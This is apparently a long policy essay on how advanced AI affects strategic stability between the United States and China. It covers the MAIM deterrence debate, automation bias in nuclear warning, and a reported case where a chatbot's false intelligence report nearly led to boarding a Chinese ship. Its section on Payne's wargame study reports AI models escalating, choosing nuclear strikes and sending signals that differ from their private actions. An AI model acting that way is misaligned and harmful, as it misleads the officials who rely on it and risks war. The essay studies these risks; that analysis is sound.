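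In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that breakthroughs towards AGI will be fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicise their progress. The November report weakens that assumption. A company may also want to hold back a model because it is unsafe or competitors would copy it.

### If there is too little time

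Delaney thinks MAIM is best suited to AI progress at a moderate speed. If superintelligence arrives too quickly, China may not notice until it is too late to intervene. If progress is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, so China would have nothing to prevent. An intelligence explosion lasting from several months to a few years would give China a reason to act and time to do so.

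Abecassis worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival needs two months to notice a recursion, one to confirm it and one to decide and act. If the recursion takes six months, the rival has two months to spare. If it takes six weeks, it is over before the rival notices. A government that expected a recursion this fast would have to act before it began, based on a guess about what a laboratory was going to do, so the expectation of fast progress can lead to an early attack.

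Arnold distinguishes between false negatives, in which a state misses a real bid for dominance, and false positives, in which it attacks something harmless. For instance, Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence when it was really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

A small calculation shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose that a real bid is under way in one case out of 20. The rival's intelligence service detects 90% of real bids but also raises the alarm in 10% of harmless cases. In 1,000 cases, it would correctly detect 45 of the 50 real bids and raise 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms would be true. If it waited for a second, independent sign that was equally reliable, about four-fifths of its alarms would be true. But it would then miss 19% of real bids instead of 10%, and the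 delay might let others succeed. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

Better spying would help, but Arnold points out that the access a state needs to monitor a laboratory also lets it steal the laboratory's work. The laboratory's government can't easily tell whether a spy is monitoring or stealing. Each side also has an incentive to hide its progress or spread false information about it. Better surveillance could therefore reduce the risk of a mistaken attack while making the two governments more hostile.

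### If nobody can say where the line is

AI takes over research gradually, which makes the change harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. The United States could expand its data centres and automate a little more research each month without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fully autonomous recursion is a usable redline, meaning a limit that a rival must not cross. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise redlines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the limit.

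The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would know afterwards if an attack had cut off a country's electricity, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether people still direct a laboratory's research. AI already seems to be speeding up Anthropic's research, but people still take part, so this is not the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It is hard to say how far human involvement would have to fall before it was.

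Iran's nuclear programme may be a better comparison, and Hendrycks and Khoja also make it. The programme, too, advanced gradually, and Iran's enemies did eventually attack. But for years international inspectors could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium, and there is no comparable measure of how far research has been automated.

Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to make redlines more precise over time, with the threat of sabotage encouraging states to accept the inspections. Abecassis sees this as circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat but would get them only if the threat was already credible. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than AI, though that would be much closer to blackmail. Or it could start with a deal that needed little inspection, such as one to declare the largest data centres, and build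 on that.

Abecassis would move the redline much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than research, and a rival would have more time to respond. But such limits would have serious drawbacks, because they would delay useful AI and require governments to act while the danger still seemed remote.

### If the damage does not last

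Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is 12 months from a decisive capability and China is 20 months away. If Chinese sabotage costs the United States six months, its lead shrinks to two months. If China does the same again, it moves four months ahead, and the United States now has the stronger reason to sabotage China. Sabotage would have to be repeated and mutual, or lead to an agreement, to prevent superintelligence rather than change who builds it first.

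If the damage lasted only a few weeks, China would have provoked a nuclear power for little gain. Washington would know this and would probably ignore the threat. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them, because developers can return to an earlier version of a model and use other hardware. In war games he has seen, the two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued developing AI at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which attacks, even open ones, halted AI development.

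Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have raised a more basic problem. A state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its AI programme, because complying means giving the programme up, while defying the threat only risks losing it.

In a simple model, superintelligence is worth 100 to the racing state, giving up is worth 0, and a failed attempt costs C. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the expected value of racing is 100(1 − s) − Cs. (All the values are illustrative.)

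| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Cost of a failed attempt | Value of racing | Does the state race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| 95% | 10 | −4.5 | No |
| 80% | 40 | −12 | No |

The threat of sabotage deters a bid for superintelligence if sabotage is almost certain to succeed, or if failure would bring losses much larger than the programme's cost. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can be that reliable, so he thinks MAIM would have to depend on a threat of wider punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

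Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. It might choose less dangerous research methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but they fall short of deterring the state from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja also do not explain in detail what the rivals should do once they learn that the state intends to race regardless.

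### Is it like nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, but under MAIM a country acts before its rival has attacked anyone, to stop the rival from becoming too strong. Supporters often call this preemption, but it would usually be a preventive attack.

Mazarr argues that Cold War stability depended on both sides having forces that could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat to strike first permanent. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. They also doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

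Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two kinds of deterrence work differently, but they think critics overstate the difference. Because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. The racing state only has to expect its project to fail. This is a good answer to Wildeford and Delaney's worry that such attacks would be hard to trace. It does not answer Mazarr, because MAIM works only if striking first has some benefit, and so it fails Schelling's test of stability.

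Their stronger reply is that the danger comes from the race. States would fear a rival's superintelligence, misjudge its progress and consider attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Announced limits and a known sequence of responses might make a panicked attack less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that both a race and a deterrence regime could lead to nuclear escalation, but can't say which is more dangerous.

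They do argue that MAIM could become more dangerous over time, because AI may help laboratories find and fix their own weaknesses, so that covert sabotage and cyberattack stop working. Missiles would then be the only credible threat left. Without the lower steps of the escalation ladder, the racing state would lose its chances to stop before a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in it. An American president who had never taken the idea seriously might see the first act of sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

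Someone can expect MAIM to happen without wanting it. In Delaney's account, whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how much worse a future under American dominance would be than one shared with China. People who disagree about these questions will want opposite policies for data centres. Supporters of MAIM would build them in remote places and stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could see inside. This is in tension with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, since weak security helps any thief. Someone who preferred an American race to superintelligence would harden the sites and promise severe retaliation.

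### Protect, threaten or reassure

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers how a state could discourage attacks on its own AI. The state could protect its AI so that an attack seems likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure a rival so that peace looks better than attacking.

Protection includes defending data centres, hiding them and keeping spare capacity, possibly in allied countries. The state pays for most of this in advance, and its companies may resist because these measures make them less efficient. Partial protection may achieve little, since an attacker can target whatever is still exposed. Mueller's protective approach also includes striking the rival's means of attack first, though that could start the war it was meant to prevent.

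Threatening retaliation costs less at first, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But a threat to respond in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, which might willingly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's. A threat to do something much worse is harder to believe, especially if the attack was small or its source uncertain. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment, although an attack small enough to hide will usually do less damage.

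Reassurance could include sharing technology, being open about AI projects or deliberately leaving them vulnerable. Mueller argues that it works best when the rival receives continuing benefits that depend on its good behaviour. A single gift would not deter the rival for long. He also warns that a country's reputation changes slowly, so restraint in AI might do little to soften Beijing's view of the United States.

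These approaches can work against each other. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. The more it shares about its technology, the better its rival knows what to attack. Mueller recommends starting with measures that cause few such conflicts. For instance, being better able to trace covert attacks makes punishment more credible without threatening anyone who doesn't attack.

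Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that armed forces and economies would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. On that timetable, governments could disperse their data centres and build trust slowly. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, governments may not have time for much of this. They could still make threats and promises quickly, but rebuilding an AI industry would take more than a year.

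### Strategies for surviving a rival's progress

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also gather better intelligence about AI elsewhere, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for accidents and misuse. The plan centres on resilience, because neither country would gain much from a surprise attack that could not cripple the other.

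He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some things than others. If so, no country would gain complete dominance in a single month, and the greater danger would come from an accumulation of smaller threats, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. Sabotaging China's data centres would do little to reduce those threats. MAIM could then create a risk of war to prevent a sudden leap to dominance that was not going to happen.

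But if Ann is right, Mazarr's plan has a serious weakness, because it would give China an American promise not to attack its AI but no protection against what the United States might do after gaining a decisive lead. Mazarr also wants each country to understand its rival's AI as well as possible while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. These goals conflict, because if both countries succeed at hiding, neither will understand the other's AI very well.

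*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, proposes a plan meant to depend less on a particular forecast. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. The plan would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible.

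Resilience is attractive when forecasts disagree so much, because it would be useful if AI progressed slowly, if China took the lead or if a laboratory had a serious accident. Jackson (2026) adds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge over time. A country that recovers quickly from accidents can keep using AI while others stop to repair the damage.

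A country can withstand a rival's progress only if its defences keep up. If superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, resilience would only delay the danger. Protecting American data centres also does little to reassure China, which fears what they might produce. It could even alarm China, because the United States would be freer to race for superintelligence if its AI were safe from sabotage.

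The strategy would stabilise the rivalry more if China could follow it too. The United States might even be safer if some Chinese defences were strong, particularly those that protect China's ability to retaliate.

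## What threatens stability if AI changes armed forces gradually?

If Ben is right, AI will spread through armed forces over many years, and neither the United States nor China will suddenly be able to disarm the other, so neither would have much reason to bomb the other's AI laboratories. But both would rely for years on systems that usually work and sometimes fail badly. A warning system might report missiles that don't exist, or an analyst might believe something that a chatbot made up. Either mistake could start a war that neither government intended.

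Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, has the most developed theory of this danger. He admits that there is almost no direct evidence, because armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear systems. There are good arguments both for and against the view that AI will make nuclear war more likely, and he tries to explain when each side would be right.

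### When trust and performance differ

The theory compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works. At first, users tend to expect too much. If a system disappoints them early enough, armed forces never adopt it and little harm follows. Adopting it while they still overrate it is dangerous, because they are then prone to automation bias, the tendency to let a machine make judgements that people would make better. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews trusted a system too much when it misidentified friendly aircraft, and they shot some of them down.

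Accidents and disappointments then reduce trust, while engineers go on improving the technology. Eventually it works better than its reputation suggests, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. About a decade ago, survey research suggested that soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. With more experience, users may come to trust the technology about as much as it deserves, or they may never do so, since a bad accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. Some technologies skip the cycle, as DVD players did when they improved steadily and people's expectations rose with them.

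To see why the early period is so dangerous, suppose that an officer checks every alarm from a missile-warning system. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

| Warning system | False alarms | Share the officer catches | False alarms the officer passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, or AI that commanders refuse to use | 1 a year | 99% | 1 in 100 years |
| AI that the officer trusts too much | 1 in 10 years | 50% | 1 in 20 years |
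| AI that the officer trusts as much as it deserves | 1 in 10 years | 99% | 1 in 1,000 years |

The AI makes a tenth as many mistakes as the old system, but false alarms get past a trusting officer five times as often as before. With a careful officer, they get through a tenth as often. Engineers who tested only the machine would miss this difference. A trust gap also does harm, because it leaves the country with the older system. Horowitz thinks a small gap might still be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

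### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, expected a real American attack to be much larger, and he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. Oko had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

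Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the danger, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to order a launch, and Soviet ground radars would soon have shown that no missiles were coming. But Petrov did catch the error at the first opportunity, before the Soviet leadership had to decide anything.

Oko did not use machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that people wrote. A modern version that did would need examples of nuclear attacks, and there are hardly any, so its makers would have to simulate them. The system could then fail when the real sky looked different from the simulated one. An enemy or a third party might also hack the system or feed it false signals.

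A future officer in Petrov's position might have worked for years with a system that had never been wrong, and the system might give its report a confidence level of 99.8%. A government that trusted the system completely might have decided it no longer needed an officer on watch.

Experiments suggest this worry is realistic. Horowitz describes a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which some participants did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and others had no aid. Those without the aid performed better. Participants with the aid missed events it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

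Horowitz later ran an experiment with Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military AI, in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, while greater knowledge and experience reduced this bias. This is encouraging because armed forces can train their officers. But the participants had nothing at stake, and neither experiment can show how a trained officer would behave with ten minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack was real.

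### Why insecure states take more risks

A state's nuclear forces also affect how much risk it accepts. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to use AI in dangerous ways. If it expects its submarines to survive an attack, it can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. A state that fears losing its leaders and missiles within minutes has more reason to let a machine respond.

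Suppose that a state sees a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a surprise attack, and that an automatic launch system would add a 1-in-2,000 chance of launching by mistake. If the state has a 95% chance of being able to retaliate anyway, the automatic system makes the difference in only one year in 20,000, so it is a terrible bargain. If that chance is only 20%, the system makes the difference in one year in 1,250. Leaders who thought a failure to retaliate as bad as an accidental launch might then accept it. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

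Fear of such an attack can lead states to automate parts of the nuclear launch process, as with Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it gave local commanders the authority to launch and fired rockets that broadcast the order. The United States also had a system that delivered launch orders automatically, but only after a person had activated it.

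Perimeter may also have had a calming effect. A Soviet leader who trusted it did not have to launch at the first ambiguous alarm, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Horowitz similarly suggests that uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers might make a small nuclear power more secure, because they could stay at sea or in the air for months. However, an accident on board would be more dangerous with no crew to deal with it.

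The theory predicts that the United States will be cautious, and American policy mostly fits that prediction. In 2016, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said he wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, partly because of its nuclear mission. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

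Horowitz expects Russia to take more risks and points to its interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo. He reasons that Russia's conventional forces are weaker than America's, so it may depend on its nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is a different weakness from having nuclear weapons that might not survive an attack. Russia's huge arsenal is spread over silos, trucks and submarines, so if only its ability to retaliate mattered, Russia should be almost as cautious as the United States. If either weakness counts as a reason to take risks, the theory can explain nearly any risky choice after the fact. A better test would be whether North Korea or Pakistan, which Horowitz also expects to find automation tempting, automate their forces before more secure powers do.

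Horowitz bases his argument about China on its political system, not its second-strike capability. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and AI could reduce the number of people who might disobey an order to launch. Many autocrats also set rival military organisations against one another, which makes central control harder. China mostly doesn't, so Horowitz thinks it would be even more inclined to centralise. However, a leader this worried about control might hesitate to give any of it to a machine.

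The second-strike argument suggests that automation would have been tempting to China during the long period when its nuclear force was small. The larger and more varied force it is now building should make it more cautious, unless American sensors or missile defences persuade Beijing that even this force would not survive.

A secure state might also choose to automate its forces to make its threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments in which Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea by asking British members of parliament and members of the public about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. The experiments found that nuclear threats could be more credible when backed by an automated system, because people then had less control over whether to carry them out. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken can make a threat not to swerve more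 credible by throwing away the steering wheel. In a real crisis, the other side would also have to be convinced that people had really given up this control.

### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

Payne's own study tested how three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) would behave as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

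In every turn, both players first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew.

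No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and the models showed little sign of the taboo that has helped keep human leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945.

Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but a third of those with a deadline. These percentages are rough because each model played only twelve such games. But if the effect is real, an official who adds "we must decide by midnight" to a question could get very different advice from the same system.

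The study is weaker evidence about what governments would do. The models risked no real cities and had no generals or allies to argue with them. Every game had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, whereas the Cuban missile crisis ended when both sides gave something up. A model that behaves ruthlessly in a game with a winner might advise a real president differently. All three models are now dated, and newer ones might play quite differently.

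An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. This is a reason to worry about AI advisers, even though some nuclear powers have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Under such a pledge, a tired official with automation bias could still follow bad advice while counting as the human in the loop.

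### The Chinese ship

The Pentagon is currently concentrating its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work rather than nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisited an article they had written two years earlier and found that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat", though some work continues, for instance on protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack. In the war with Iran, the Pentagon used AI to support analysis and planning. Scharre and Depp also saw modest progress towards agreement among nuclear powers that people should control nuclear weapons. If they are right, an AI mistake that leads to a crisis may be more likely to start with an ordinary intelligence report than in nuclear command.

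This may nearly have happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to a CNN article published in September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a false report made using AI circulated in the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

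Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes what CNN's sources said about the role of AI. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

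The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* and Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, describe the chatbot's part in the same way. The story is detailed and plausible, but these accounts all repeat CNN, the only public source of evidence for it, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

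One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) says the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have taken a long series of further decisions. In a similar mistake in 1993, American officials wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier than that inspection, but still a long way from nuclear war.

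The Yinhe affair also shows that intelligence services could make this kind of mistake without AI. The same caution applies to blaming AI for the American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using AI to select targets on a large scale in that war. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, investigators mainly blamed an analyst's note that others had missed and computer systems that did not share information.

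In the case of the Chinese ship, AI seems to have made a mistake and then made it harder to notice. Commanders are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and nothing about this one made them suspicious until late. They apparently didn't know at first that a machine had been involved, so this was not the usual problem of trusting a machine too much. Requiring analysts to label conclusions that come from AI would be an easy remedy. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the US military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets.

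Better chatbots would make fewer mistakes per report, but analysts would probably use them for more reports. In an illustrative case, analysts write 1,000 reports a year with AI and 2% contain a serious error, which makes 20 bad reports. If the error rate falls to 0.2% but the number of reports rises to 50,000, 100 are bad. The people who check reports would also have fifty times as many to read, and more reason to assume that each one was right.

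China's public reaction was fairly mild. In Feng's article, Chinese analysts called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, and Shen Yi of Fudan University warned against putting speed before verification. But the Americans had called off the operation. If they had boarded the ship, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that a chatbot was to blame. Washington could give that explanation through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to in September, but it couldn't use the channel to prove the explanation true.

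### Accidents between autonomous weapons

Weapons that act without waiting for an operator could leave people even less time to catch a mistake. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that two uncrewed patrol boats from rival navies meet, and each answers the other's last move with one that is 20% more aggressive. If a sensor error counts as a move of strength 1 and shooting starts at 10, the boats reach that point after 13 responses. If crews took ten minutes over each response, that would take more than two hours, long enough for someone to intervene by telephone. At five seconds per response, it would take about a minute. But if each boat answered with a move 20% milder than the last, the encounter would calm down however fast the machines were. The rules that navies give their machines matter at least as much as the machines' speed.

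Losing a machine may also be easier to forgive than losing people. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If robots clashed and nobody died, both governments would have an excuse to stop, provided they understood in time what had happened.

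Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that made encounters between their warships slightly less dangerous. Countries would tell each other about the autonomous systems they had deployed. This would work best in peacetime. It is hard to prove that a software error was an accident, and outsiders can't see how much autonomy a weapon has. Countries would also worry about revealing too much or helping a rival make its systems more reliable.

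Faster conventional war could put pressure on nuclear forces too. A government that feared losing a war before it had time to think might let local commanders use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as it received a warning. People also tend to rely on quick intuition under time pressure, when questioning the machine would be most useful. But Horowitz notes that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and that a country defeated quickly could not necessarily be stopped from retaliating. He is more worried about countries that use the same command systems for conventional and nuclear forces, because an attack on one could put the other at risk.

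### How AI could make a crisis safer

Many of the frightening scenarios assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Horowitz points out that commanders want weapons that work, and that leaders don't like to give up control over whether a war escalates. AI is hard to test thoroughly, which is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. People also make terrible mistakes without AI, especially when tired, angry or badly trained.

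AI might give leaders more time to respond to a missile warning. Suppose, for illustration, that detecting and assessing a launch takes six minutes and leaves a president ten to decide. If AI did the same work in two minutes, the president would have 14. The extra four minutes could be enough for a second sensor to show that the alarm was false. They would help much less if the president's advisers treated the faster answer as final, or if the other side deployed faster missiles.

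AI could also check the work of people and other machines. A system that compared every target with every analyst's note might have found the note about the Iranian school. A second AI, with different training and access to the original documents, might have cast doubt on the report on the Chinese ship. But a copy of the same chatbot might have repeated the mistake and made the report look better confirmed than it was.

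In a crisis, governments would find it especially useful to know that a rival was not preparing to attack. AI could search satellite images to confirm that missile trucks were still in their garages and that crews were not loading weapons onto bombers. Governments could use the same methods to verify arms control agreements. But if the United States could locate every Chinese missile truck, it could also target them, so China would have good reason to hide them.

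The optimistic case is strongest where AI gives people more information and they still have time to question it, and weaker where a government adopts AI because it fears having no time at all. Insecure states would gain most from extra warning, but according to Horowitz's theory they are also the most likely to use AI recklessly.

### Is faster progress safer?

Accidents may be most likely when AI improves at a moderate speed. If progress is very slow, armed forces will see that the systems aren't ready and won't use them. If it is very fast, the systems may soon become reliable enough to deserve the trust people put in them. Horowitz sees the greatest risk between these extremes, when AI is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious flaws. Fast progress could, however, bring sensors that make submarines and missile trucks easier to find. Someone who comes to expect faster progress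 might therefore worry less about accidents and more about the survival of nuclear forces.

The recent pace of AI progress doesn't clearly put the world past the dangerous stage. A model that completes METR's 12-hour software tasks half the time is very useful to a programmer, who can test the result and try again, but it would be useless for deciding whether an attack had begun. AI can improve very quickly on tasks that make officials enthusiastic about it while remaining far less reliable than a warning system needs to be.

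In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Horowitz and Kahn argued that the United States could fall behind in using existing AI if it planned mainly around a race to AGI. The acceleration of 2026 makes AGI harder to dismiss as a basis for planning. But the reported error over the Chinese ship required only a chatbot, a hurried analyst and a familiar format. Training officers to recognise the limits of such systems would be worthwhile under both Ann's and Ben's forecasts, though Ann's might leave less time for it.

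## Do leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do?

American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship because officials believed a false report, and the actual cargo didn't affect their decision until someone checked it. False beliefs about AI could mislead governments in the same way. A state may attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to prevent that, or because it wrongly thinks it has such an advantage and wants to use it.

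In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that the true rate of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about it. He doesn't think alarm alone would cause a war, because competition over AI would first have to make leaders more interested in using force, and they would then have to decide that attacking was worth the risks. So a government could share all of Ann's beliefs about AI and still hold back because it feared nuclear retaliation.

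Leaders may also believe in some of AI's supposed powers but not others. Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: irresistible offensive power, protection even from a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's politics. A president might accept James Fearon's argument that nuclear forces will survive and still fear political manipulation, which missiles do little to prevent.

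### When belief and reality differ

In this table, a "decisive" lead is one that would let its holder overcome a rival's nuclear forces.

| Would a lead in AI be decisive? | Do leaders think so? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The leader hurries. The follower is under strong pressure to attack, or to seek a deal, while it still can. |
| No | Yes | The race and the pressure to attack are the same, but over an advantage that would never have come. |
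| Yes | No | Relations are calm at first, and nobody considers a preventive war. The shock comes when someone discovers the advantage. |
| No | No | The rivalry is an ordinary one. The main dangers are accidents and old disputes, such as the one over Taiwan. |

The first two rows look the same until somebody attacks. In the first, a leader with good AI might then succeed in disarming the enemy. In the second, the leader would find that some of the enemy's submarines had survived. Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore have more influence on whether a war starts, while what AI can do has more influence on how the war ends.

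A false belief of the second kind would be hard to correct, because the leading state would say its AI can't find submarines whether or not that was true. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Secret cyberattacks could make this worse, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

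Forecasters have paid little attention to the third row. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model to study ocean currents. The model could also locate every Chinese submarine from data the US Navy already collects, but nobody has thought to try this. China has no reason to protect its submarines better, and the United States makes no threats. Then, during a crisis over Taiwan, a navy analyst discovers what the model can do. Washington makes demands that Beijing would take seriously if it knew about the discovery. Beijing doesn't know, so it refuses, and Washington has to choose between backing down and using an advantage that may not last.

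Patrick Blackett made this kind of mistake about the hydrogen bomb. He thought a small warhead was unlikely, but one already existed. Governments also have no reason to guard an advantage they have not recognised. A third country might steal the ocean model and be the first to realise what it was for.

The two governments can also hold different beliefs. If only the follower thinks a lead is decisive, the leader may be surprised when the follower attacks its data centres. If only the leader thinks so, it may be overconfident and make threats that the follower sees no reason to give in to. Forecasts that assume states share the same beliefs about AI miss both cases.

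### Would faster progress clear things up?

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful may be coming but can't tell how close a rival is to it. She cites 1945 to 1962 as a precedent, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises, including over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner and rivals could see it coming, they would have less time to misjudge one another.

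Kreps also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage. A government could use it to simulate how a blockade would affect its rival's domestic politics, or how the rival might interpret a military exercise. Countries and companies would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them and present the results. Even partly similar forecasts would give diplomats a starting point. She acknowledges that governments might trust these systems too much, and that shared systems could lead their users to make the same mistakes.

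Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks speed is a danger in itself. He points out that outside testers now get a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Brundage expects governments to behave similarly as AI becomes important to national security.

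Speed would also leave governments less time to learn. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on doctrine, diplomacy and contact between armed forces, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state might then strike on incomplete information because it believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this a preemptive war, though it would usually be a preventive one. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening.

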